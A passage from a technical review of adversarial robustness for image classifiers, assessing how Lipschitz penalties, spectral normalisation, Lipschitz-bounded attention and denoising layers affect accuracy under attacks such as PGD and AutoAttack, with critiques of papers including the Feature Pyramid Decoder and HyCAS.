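The original denoising block now seems to serve mainly as a reference point for newer designs. Gonçalves and colleagues describe it as earlier work but leave it out of their comparison of seven newer methods. Its softmax filter remains common as self-attention, but transformers use it to combine information across an input, not specifically to defend against attacks.

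## What does Lipschitz control add to adversarial training?

Lipschitz control usually makes an adversarially trained network somewhat more robust, but the largest reported gains come from comparisons with weakly regularised networks. In the best-documented CIFAR-10 test, a Lipschitz penalty raised accuracy by three percentage points under PGD and by seven to ten under ℓ2 attacks, but lowered clean accuracy by almost six points. Few results are available under AutoAttack.

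### The gap between training and test images

Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farzan Farnia, Jesse Zhang and David Tse trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 15-step PGD. The network classified 99% of attacked training images correctly, but only 50% of attacked test images. With ordinary training, it classified 100% of clean training images and 79% of clean test images correctly.

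A stronger attack during training might not close this gap, because the network already fits nearly all its training examples. Limiting the Lipschitz constant might help close it, because a network whose scores can't change sharply has fewer ways to memorise individual images. Adversarial training, in turn, encourages large margins, which a Lipschitz penalty alone does not. The adversarial training loss is low only if the correct class still has a clear margin after the attack.

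An experiment with random labels supports the idea. Adversarial training only slightly delayed AlexNet's memorisation of randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. A well-chosen limit on the spectral norms made the random labels hard to fit, while accuracy on test images with real labels stayed the same or improved.

Farnia and colleagues also proved that the error on new attacked images is at most the share of attacked training images with a margin below some threshold γ, plus a term that shrinks as γ or the number of training images grows. The proof adds small random noise to the weights and bounds how far the scores on attacked images can move. Large spectral norms amplify this noise from layer to layer and let it change the loss gradient, and therefore the attack.

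For a single-step attack on a network of d layers that all have spectral norm s, the extra term grows in proportion to

$$s^d\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,s^d\,(s+s^2+\dots+s^d)\right),$$

where κ is the smallest length of the loss gradient near any image. With five layers and ε/κ = 1, this factor is 6 for s = 1 and 63,520 for s = 2. Without an attack, ε is 0 and the factors are 1 and 32. Spectral norms therefore matter far more under attack, although smaller norms also shrink the margins and so cancel part of the benefit. When Farnia and colleagues compared AlexNet's margins relative to this kind of factor, limiting the norms tightened the bound about 100-fold for ordinary training and 100,000-fold for adversarial training.

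The theorem explains why a limit might help, but it doesn't predict a network's accuracy. It covers only the particular attack used, not every change within the budget, and it requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that the gradient never gets close to zero, but this happens when a network is almost certain of its prediction.

### Spectral normalisation with three training attacks

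Farnia and colleagues used the rescaling rule of Gouk and colleagues, which shrinks a weight matrix only when its spectral norm exceeds a limit β. They computed the norms from the true convolutions. For each network, they tried four to six values of β and chose the best on 500 held-out images.

Using the true convolution gave higher accuracy on attacked held-out images. With β = 1.6, the method of Miyato and colleagues, which uses flattened filters, left AlexNet's two convolutional layers with norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and accuracy was 55%. It was 60% when the true norms were 1.6.

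The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Rows for ordinary training show accuracy on clean images, and the other rows show accuracy under the attack used in training. WRM's attack has no fixed budget and instead maximises the loss minus a penalty on the squared size of the perturbation.

| Network | Training | Training images | Training images, normalised | Test images | Test images, normalised |
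|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 79 | 79 |
| AlexNet | Single-step, ℓ2 | 98 | 93 | 54 | 63 |
| AlexNet | PGD, ℓ2 | 99 | 92 | 50 | 62 |
| AlexNet | PGD, ℓ∞ | 99 | 86 | 44 | 54 |
| AlexNet | WRM | 100 | 76 | 61 | 65 |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 80 | 83 |
| ResNet | PGD, ℓ2 | 99 | 100 | 49 | 55 |
| ResNet | PGD, ℓ∞ | 98 | 72 | 44 | 53 |

Adding Lipschitz control raised AlexNet's test accuracy by 9 points with single-step ℓ2 training, 11 with ℓ2 PGD (12 if calculated from the rounded figures) and 4 with WRM. With ℓ2 PGD, it also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 49 points to 30.

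Without adversarial training, normalisation had less effect on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it made no difference to two versions of AlexNet, but added one point for an Inception network, three for the ResNet and four to five for fully connected networks. It changed nothing on MNIST or SVHN, and three of the four networks tested there did best with no limit. Normalisation alone made AlexNet more robust to attack than ordinary training did, but adversarial training helped more, and combining the two helped most.

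Farnia and colleagues found that normalisation raised accuracy under attack in 19 of 20 CIFAR-10 comparisons across six architectures, and left it unchanged in the other. They did not repeat their training runs, but the gains are too consistent to be chance. Parseval training helped much less consistently, and sometimes made an adversarially trained network worse.

However, the baseline was weak, because the main experiments used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation, all of which can reduce overfitting. In a separate comparison on held-out images, AlexNet trained with ℓ2 PGD had 48% accuracy under attack without regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. Weight decay alone raised accuracy by 7 points, more than half of the 12-point gain from spectral normalisation. Tuning might have increased the gain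 from weight decay, since Farnia and colleagues used only one strength for it but tried several values of β.

The attacks were also modest by later standards, with at most 15 PGD steps. The ℓ2 budget of about 2.44 isn't comparable to RobustBench's 0.5. Farnia and colleagues set it to 5% of the average image's length, which implies an average length of about 49. With pixel values between 0 and 1, even a completely white CIFAR-10 image has a length of only 55.4, so their networks must have used rescaled pixel values.

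Normalisation added 24% to AlexNet's training time in ordinary training but only 5% in adversarial training with ℓ2 PGD, where the attack takes up most of the time.

### A penalty based on Toeplitz matrices

Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, tested a penalty on a much larger network and used a stronger attack. They start from a faster way to bound a convolution's spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of its matrix. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so its full matrix is a Toeplitz matrix, which repeats the same numbers along each diagonal. The spectral norm of this matrix can't exceed the largest factor by which the filter multiplies any wave pattern.

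For a mean over three neighbours, that factor never exceeds 1. For a filter with weights −1, 2 and −1, it is 2 − 2cos ω for a pattern of frequency ω, and it reaches 4 when the pattern alternates between neighbouring positions. A convolutional layer has a separate factor $f_{ij}$ for each pair of output channel i and input channel j, and two frequencies because images have two dimensions. The bound is then

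$$\sigma(W)\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_i\;\max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\sum_j |f_{ij}(\omega_1,\omega_2)|^2}\;.$$

For 3×3 filters, Araujo and colleagues search for each maximum on a grid of 100 frequency pairs. For filters with 32 channels, this took 0.63 milliseconds, compared with 4.93 for ten rounds of power iteration. The result averaged 98.4% of the true norm because a grid can miss the exact peak, so a certificate would need a safety factor.

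The formula can also greatly overestimate the spectral norm, because it takes a separate maximum for each output channel. A layer that returns 64 channels unchanged has a spectral norm of 1, but the formula gives √64 = 8.

With B(θᵢ) for the bound on layer i, the training loss for one image is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_i\|\theta_i\|_F\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\log B(\theta_i).$$

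The first term is adversarial training, and the second is a form of weight decay. The third is the logarithm of the product bound, so halving any layer's bound lowers the loss by the same amount, about 0.0055 with the λ₂ of 0.008 used on CIFAR-10. Araujo and colleagues include batch normalisation in the penalty but leave out the final layer, so the method does not fix a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

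They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. They attacked it with 200-step PGD from ten starting points, and with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack at two budgets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.4 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 33.4 |
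| CIFAR-10 | With penalty, power iteration | 78.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | With penalty, Toeplitz bound | 80.8 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 59.1 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | With penalty, Toeplitz bound | 55.2 | 21.5 | 29.4 | 22.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the Toeplitz penalty raised accuracy by 3.1 points under PGD, and by 7.0 and 10.4 points under the two ℓ2 attacks. Araujo and colleagues report a spread of 0.2 points under PGD and about two points under the ℓ2 attacks, so all three gains are well above it. The ℓ2 gains are probably larger because the networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, while a spectral norm limits changes measured in ℓ2.

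The comparison with power iteration is less clear. The Toeplitz version did 2.3 points better under PGD, but the differences under the ℓ2 attacks are close in size to the spread. Both versions also used the same λ₂, which may suit one better than the other.

The penalty reduced clean accuracy by 5.6 points. Adversarial training with a larger budget can also trade clean accuracy for robustness, so a fairer baseline would be an adversarially trained network with about 81% clean accuracy. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the penalty improves the trade-off or just gives up more accuracy for more robustness.

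The adversarially trained baseline was not especially strong either. Its accuracy under PGD was 42.6%, while the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% under AutoAttack, which is usually a harder test. AutoAttack would probably also lower the penalised network's 45.7%, perhaps to about the older network's level. All the networks trained for 200 epochs, so some of the penalised network's gain could also come from less overfitting late in training.

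On ImageNet, Araujo and colleagues added a Lipschitz penalty to adversarial training of a ResNet-101 with five-step PGD. The penalty raised clean accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9%. Accuracy under 30-step PGD at 8/255 rose only from 11.8% to 12.3%, while accuracy at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 2 and 3 rose by 3.0 to 3.6 points. They report no spread for ImageNet, so the half-point gain under PGD could be chance. The stronger of the two penalties they tried did better on every measure, so an even stronger one might have helped more.

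### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

A Lipschitz penalty can also act on the training loss instead of the weights. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, read single-step adversarial training as a penalty on the average length of the loss gradient, since one attack step of size ε raises the loss by about ε times that length. They add a penalty on the largest:

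$$\operatorname{mean}_x\, L(x)\;+\;\varepsilon\,\operatorname{mean}_x\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*\;+\;\lambda\,\max_x\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_* .$$

The maximum gradient length is a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant of the loss, because the loss may be steeper between the images. In practice, the maximum is taken over one training batch at a time. If four images have gradients of length 1, 1, 1 and 9, reducing the 9 to 5 lowers the average by 1 and the maximum by 4, so penalising the maximum concentrates on the most vulnerable image. The estimate is also far smaller than a product bound. For the networks that Finlay and colleagues studied, product bounds were at least 10¹², while the steepest slopes they measured were mostly below 10.

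They also added a layer that flattens large scores by normalising each score z and replacing it with t·tanh(z/t), where t is learned. The table gives results for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10. The median distance is the size of the ℓ2 perturbation at which half the test images are misclassified, and accuracies are in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Median distance | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
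| Ordinary | 95.9 | 0.09 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, tanh | 96.0 | 0.34 | 76.0 | 26.7 |
| Adversarial | 96.4 | 0.30 | 86.5 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial, Lipschitz | 95.9 | 0.31 | 87.5 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial, tanh | 96.2 | 0.61 | 87.3 | 37.6 |
| Adversarial, Lipschitz, tanh | 95.9 | 0.56 | 87.9 | 36.2 |

The Lipschitz penalty added about one percentage point at the smallest budget and almost nothing elsewhere. With the tanh layer, it slightly reduced the median distance. The tanh layer produced the large improvement, which is probably partly gradient masking. An ordinary network with this layer kept 26.7% accuracy at 8/255 without adversarial training, and tanh can weaken gradients, as in the denoiser of Niu and colleagues. Finlay and colleagues also ran a black-box attack, but only on 1,000 images with 5,000 iterations, and it was weaker than PGD on every network.

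The paper's headline gain of 11 points in ℓ2 has a similar problem. The paper compares 78.4% error at a budget of 1.5 with 89.9% for an earlier method, but the network with 78.4% error used both the tanh layer and the Lipschitz penalty, without adversarial training.

Finlay and colleagues used very mild adversarial training, with a single step and an ℓ2 budget of 0.01, a fiftieth of RobustBench's. They did not tune this budget or the strength of the penalty. Their results therefore give little evidence of what the penalty would add to a well-trained PGD baseline.

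A companion paper, *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018), reports a clearer gain. It left out the tanh layer and also tested CIFAR-100, where the Lipschitz penalty raised accuracy from 46.2% to 53.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, and from 38.3% to 44.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, with hardly any change on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty cut the steepest measured slope of the network's output from 5.22 to 2.14, but the median distance rose only from 0.30 to 0.31. The steepest slope comes from a single test image, so reducing it may do little for the rest.

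They then raised the training budget to 0.1, with λ = 0.1. Accuracy at 8/255 was still only 8.4%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues. They did not train a network with this budget and no Lipschitz penalty, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

Qin and colleagues got a larger gain on ImageNet with a local-linearity penalty, which limits how much the gradient changes within the perturbation budget, as neither paper's penalty does.

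### Searching for the worst pair of points

Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation looks for the perturbation that breaks the Lipschitz limit by the most, whereas the penalty of Khan and colleagues tries only random ones. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, instead penalises

$$\max\left(0,\;\max_{r}\frac{\|f(x+r)-f(x)\|}{\|r\|}-K\right),$$

where K is the chosen limit and f the network. The search starts in a random direction and uses a gradient to turn it towards the direction in which the output changes most. One such step is usually enough, and it costs one extra backward pass. The length of the perturbation is random, so the penalty acts at several distances.

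This penalty resembles adversarial training, but its attack increases the change in output instead of the classification loss, so it needs no labels. If K is 0 and the perturbation has a fixed length, the penalty becomes virtual adversarial training, an earlier method for learning from partly labelled data. TRADES adds a similar term to the ordinary loss on labelled images.

Terjék designed the method mainly for image generators and measured their image quality, so it has not been shown to improve adversarial robustness. In a classification test with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, it reached 83.5% clean accuracy, compared with 82.5% for virtual adversarial training. The search also does not guarantee that the limit holds. In one generator experiment, K was 1, but the measured gradient lengths settled at about 5.

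### Removing small activations after training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, modify adversarially trained networks. Before certain layers, they set to zero every activation whose absolute value is below a threshold. The threshold is 1/256 of the largest activation at that point in the network over the training images, so finding it takes one pass through the data and no retraining.

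On CIFAR-10, this raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 70.69% to 71.70%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to 93.20%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.67% to 44.00%. The baselines were the most robust or second most robust models on RobustBench at the time, so they were much stronger than those in the earlier studies. The change leaves the weights as they were, so variation between training runs cannot explain the gains.

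The Lipschitz explanation is doubtful, though. If the largest activation is 10, the threshold is about 0.039. When an activation rises from 0.038 to 0.040, its thresholded value jumps from 0 to 0.040, and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. Chen and colleagues instead use an "empirical Lipschitz constant", which compares the size of a layer's output with the size of its input rather than measuring how much the output changes when the input does.

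The jumps also resemble those of the defence that keeps only the k largest activations, whose apparent robustness under AutoAttack mostly disappeared under an adapted attack. Here the jumps are small, and Chen and colleagues concluded from tests with adaptive and transferred attacks that their method does not overstate robustness. But a gain of about one point could still come from gradients that are slightly less useful to an attacker.

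### Vision transformers

Recent work extends Lipschitz penalties to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine them with self-attention. Since standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound its slope near a given input. Part of their bound depends on the two largest attention weights for a position, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

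$$p_1\,(1-p_1+p_2).$$

This is 0.5, its highest possible value, when attention is split equally between two patches. It falls to about 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and to 0.005 for equal weights on 200 patches. Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is split equally between two patches, and least sensitive when it is concentrated on one or spread over all of them.

Their penalty, JaSMin, discourages the sensitive case. They report that it lowers the slope of the whole model and improves its robustness on CIFAR and Imagenette. They also show that gradients through attention vanish at both insensitive extremes, which can slow training. Vanishing gradients could also weaken gradient-based attacks, so black-box tests are particularly important here.

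Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, control the slope less directly, by randomly skipping parts of a small vision transformer during training, deeper layers more often. On CIFAR-10 they report better accuracy under a single-step attack, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, with clean accuracy close to the baseline's and less computation. Skipping layers at random also reduces overfitting in general, so the better robustness may not come from a smaller Lipschitz constant.

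*LipShiFT* (2025) describes a certifiable vision model that replaces attention with an operation that shifts features between positions. Its AutoAttack results at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 are competitive with those of Lipschitz-constrained convolutional networks. This comparison tests how well the constraint carries over to another architecture, but it doesn't measure what the constraint would add to adversarial training. Under the same attack and budget, the largest network built from convex potential layers reaches 71.3% accuracy. Its certified accuracy at that radius is 64.4%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures.

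## Can Lipschitz limits and denoising layers work in one network?

A network can contain denoising layers and still have a small Lipschitz bound, but not if those layers use the non-local filters that worked best for Xie and colleagues, because those filters have no finite Lipschitz constant. A mean filter has one, but adding its output back to the features can double the network's bound at every block. Two published systems come close to combining the approaches, but neither gives reliable evidence that the combination helps.

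### Why non-local filters have no finite constant

With one position and one channel, the dot-product filter multiplies x by its similarity to itself, x², and returns

$$y = x^3 .$$

The slope of x³ is 3x², which has no upper limit. Moving x from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 0.33, while moving it from 10 to 10.1 changes the output by 30.3. A larger feature map doesn't help, because the filter still returns x³ at every position if each one has the same single activation x.

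Standard softmax attention has no finite Lipschitz constant either, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. The softmax version computes a true average, so its output can't exceed the largest input, but that doesn't limit how fast the output can change. Suppose one channel has the activations 0, s and −s at three positions, and the similarity of two positions is e raised to the product of their activations. The position with activation 0 gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If its activation rises slightly, weight shifts from −s to s, and the output initially rises (1 + 2s²)/3 times as fast as the activation. That factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

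Pixel values are bounded, so the features of a trained network are too, and on a bounded set both filters have a finite Lipschitz constant. That constant can still be far too large for a useful certificate. For the dot-product filter, the constant is 3m, where m is the largest possible average squared length of the feature vectors. If 256 channels all have activations of size 1, m is 256 and the constant is at least 768. Kim and colleagues add that the range of each layer's inputs depends on the weights of earlier layers. Passing the inputs through a sigmoid would keep the range fixed, but could make gradients vanish.

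### Attention with a finite bound

Kim and colleagues' alternative, L2 attention, bases the weights on distance:

$$f(x_i,x_j)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|\theta(x_i)-\theta(x_j)\|_2^2}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Distant features now get little weight, so they affect the average less. Both positions must use the same embedding θ, because the Lipschitz constant can be infinite if the embeddings differ. Even with a shared embedding, the ℓ2 bound on the constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of positions. For the feature maps after res2, with 3,136 positions and 256 channels, the bound is about 79 if the layer has one attention head and all its weight matrices have norm 1. If the rest of the network had a constant of 1, certifying an image at a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 16, compared with 0.2 without this layer.

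Dividing the layer's output by its bound removes this factor but weakens the layer. Kim and colleagues tried this in a small language model, using the ℓ∞ bound. The model's best test loss was 1.029 with 16 layers, while ordinary attention reached 1.017 with eight. They didn't test robustness to attack.

Other designs leave similar gaps:

- LipsFormer compares features by the angle between them, which requires dividing each vector by its length. A small constant in the denominator keeps the slope finite for vectors near zero. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code may set this constant to zero, and that LipsFormer doesn't constrain its weight matrices during training.
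- *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer with a constant of 1 for changes to the position being processed, if its context stays fixed, and a finite constant for changes to the context. An image attack can change both at once, so a certificate would have to account for both.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz attention better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

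### A safe filter in an unsafe block

A 3×3 mean filter has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1 if its borders wrap around, so that opposite edges count as neighbours. The total squared change can't grow, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, and each input contributes to nine averages with weight one-ninth. If the filter instead averages only the neighbours that exist at an edge, the constant can slightly exceed 1.

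A median filter removes isolated activations better but is less safe in ℓ2, because it can enlarge a perturbation. In the row 9, 0, 5, 9, 0, the 5 is the median of all three groups of three consecutive values. Raising it to 6 changes three outputs by 1 each, so an input change of 1 becomes an ℓ2 output change of √3. For a 3×3 median filter, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 3.

The denoising block adds the filtered features, multiplied by the matrix W of its 1×1 convolution, to the original ones. For a mean filter with constant 1, this gives

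$$\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2 \;\le\; (1+\|W\|_2)\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

If ‖W‖ is 1, each denoising block can double the Lipschitz bound, so four can multiply it by 16. The margin needed at 36/255 then rises from 0.2 to 3.2. With a denoising block after each of the 50 residual blocks, the factor would be about 10¹⁵.

The block can use Parseval networks' solution for residual sums and return a weighted average, (1 − α)x + αWy, with ‖W‖ at most 1 and α between 0 and 1. With α = ½ and W equal to the identity, a uniform change keeps its full size, while a pattern that repeats every three positions is halved.

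This block has a constant of 1, but its output is exactly half that of the original block, and such rescaling alone doesn't enlarge the certified radius. The network has to learn to represent the evidence for each class in smooth patterns that the block doesn't shrink. Orthogonal layers don't shrink changes in their input, but a denoising filter has to shrink some changes to be useful. A constrained network can therefore include mean filters, but it may have smaller margins than one without them.

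A Lipschitz penalty on the other layers is easier to combine with non-local filters because it doesn't require a finite bound for the whole network, but it wouldn't certify robustness.

### The Feature Pyramid Decoder

Li and colleagues' Feature Pyramid Decoder combines denoising layers with what they call a Lipschitz constraint. An image passes through most of a residual network twice. On the first pass, dot-product filters smooth the features in the early blocks, and a restoration module rebuilds an image from them. Another filter cleans this image, which then passes through the same blocks for classification. The decoder's SVHN results showed signs of gradient masking.

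The Lipschitz part is a tanh function that keeps each class score between −1 and 1. This limits the range of the scores but not how fast they change with the input. For example, tanh(1000x) rises from 0 to 0.76 as x goes from 0 to 0.001. The dot-product filters before the tanh also have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the network is not Lipschitz-constrained.

At first, the network trains only to restore noisy images. Once the restoration error falls below a threshold, training also includes classification and feeds the restored images back in as further examples. The table shows how three of the parts affected accuracy on MNIST, without adversarial training. The attack was forty-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and accuracies are in per cent.

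| Added part | White-box, without → with | Transferred, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh on the scores | 0.28 → 0.25 | 61.24 → 69.11 |
| Filters between early blocks | 0.32 → 7.44 | 53.77 → 42.41 |
| Training on restored images | 8.60 → 25.55 | 51.08 → 62.72 |

Tanh gave no white-box protection. The filters added seven points but made the network more vulnerable to transferred examples. The largest white-box gain came from the training method, but the complete system still failed under the stronger 100-step attack.

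Adding the decoder to adversarial training had mixed results. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under 100-step ℓ∞ PGD from 76% to 64%, but raised accuracy under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 1.5 from 92% to 97%. On SVHN, Li and colleagues tested three architectures at 8/256. The transferred column shows averages over 15 tests for adversarial training alone and for the combination.

| Architecture | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, decoder | PGD, both | Transferred, adversarial training → both |
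|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 36 | 44 | 47 | 85.7 → 80.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 30 | 35 | 84.9 → 84.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 36 | 80 | 78 | 91.6 → 80.1 |

Combining Lipschitz limits with denoising layers raised accuracy by 9 to 42 points under white-box PGD, but not on transferred examples. Lower clean accuracy, which fell from 96% to 86% for ResNeXt-50, partly explains the lack of improvement on transferred examples. Still, improvement only under white-box attack again suggests gradient masking.

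Li and colleagues also tested the decoder without adversarial training on two collections of object photographs, against forty-step PGD at 8/256. Accuracy was 61.8% on Caltech-101 and 49.8% on Caltech-256, compared with about 27% and 0% for the ordinary network. They report no results with adversarial training for these datasets.

### HyCAS

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, introduced HyCAS, which relies on a Lipschitz limit and random noise. It is not a plain denoising design, since it adds noise to the features. It replaces each convolution with three parallel streams and takes a weighted average of their outputs:

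- a convolution with a spectral norm of at most 1;
- a convolution with randomly drawn filters, rescaled to the same limit;
- a low-pass filter that removes fine detail from the feature maps, followed by a normalised convolution.

The low-pass filter is the part most like denoising. Each stream also has "attention noise", a random mask with values between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the features by the mask and adds the result to the original features, so a mask value of 0.3 turns an activation of 10 into 13. For a fixed mask, this step can at most double a change in the features.

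Dhar and colleagues state that a network built from such blocks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. But the product bound doubles with every block, so their training algorithm shrinks the last layer's weights until the estimated bound for the whole network is 2. This step is valid if the estimate is correct. Like any rescaling of the scores, though, it can't enlarge the certified radius.

A more basic doubt is that Dhar and colleagues' proof of the bound of 2 assumes that a mask doesn't depend on the features, but in their appendix they compute attention maps from the features and add noise to them. If the mask for one channel depends on another channel, the network multiplies one function of the features by another. The slope can then grow without limit, as in the dot-product filter, so the bound no longer follows.

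### What the HyCAS certificates cover

HyCAS has two certificates, both for ℓ2 changes. One is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and takes a majority vote. If p is a lower confidence limit on the winning class's share of the votes, the certified radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The other certificate averages the class scores over the internal noise and divides the gap between the top two by 4.

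Both guarantees are probabilistic because the network estimates the votes or average scores from a sample of random passes, usually 100,000 at a 99.9% confidence level. They apply to the majority vote or the averaged scores, not to the result of a single pass.

For the certified tests, Dhar and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise but no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, HyCAS had 85.4% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 56.7% at radius 0.5 and 36.5% at radius 1. The corresponding figures for ordinary randomised smoothing were 75.3%, 43.4% and 0%. On ImageNet, HyCAS reached 72.3%, 55.6% and 40.7%.

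These results depend on the doubtful bound. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius above about 0.95. The 36.5% at a radius of 1 must therefore come from the score certificate or from an optional variant that smooths two parts of the image separately. The baselines are also puzzling, because Dhar and colleagues list LOT at 48.6% for a radius of 0.5, while *LipNeXt* lists it at only 36.3% for the smaller radius of 0.42.

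### HyCAS under attack

Dhar and colleagues trained their networks adversarially for the attack tests. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on four medical datasets. CTRW is an earlier defence that draws random convolution weights.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | CTRW | HyCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (NIH-CXR) | 74.2 | 84.5 | 86.9 |
| Bowel tissue (NCT-CRC-HE-100K) | 76.3 | 86.7 | 88.2 |
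| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 54.2 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| Retinas (EyePACS) | 58.3 | 69.7 | 71.8 |

HyCAS leads plain adversarial training by 12 to 14 points, but its lead over CTRW is within one standard deviation on every dataset. Both randomised defences may also look stronger than they are, because Dhar and colleagues hold the internal noise fixed while they create each adversarial example and report no attack that averages gradients over many draws of the noise. Their HyCAS results under PGD and Auto-PGD are identical on all four datasets, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

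The HyCAS paper doesn't compare HyCAS with and without adversarial training under the same attack. Its ablation adds one part at a time on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5.

| Network | Certified at 0.75 | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 32.4 | 57.5 |
| + normalised convolutions | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| + random projections | 40.2 | 64.8 |
| + low-pass stream | 42.3 | 66.7 |
| + attention noise | 44.3 | 70.1 |

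The normalised convolutions helped most, and the low-pass stream added about two points on each measure. These gains may depend on the order in which the components were added, and each new stream makes the network larger. Dhar and colleagues don't say whether the networks in the PGD column had adversarial training.

The full system needs about 15 times as much computation as an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, one pass takes 5.14 milliseconds per image instead of 0.33. At that speed, the 100,000 passes needed for a certificate take almost nine minutes per image, while a Lipschitz-constrained network without random components needs only one pass.
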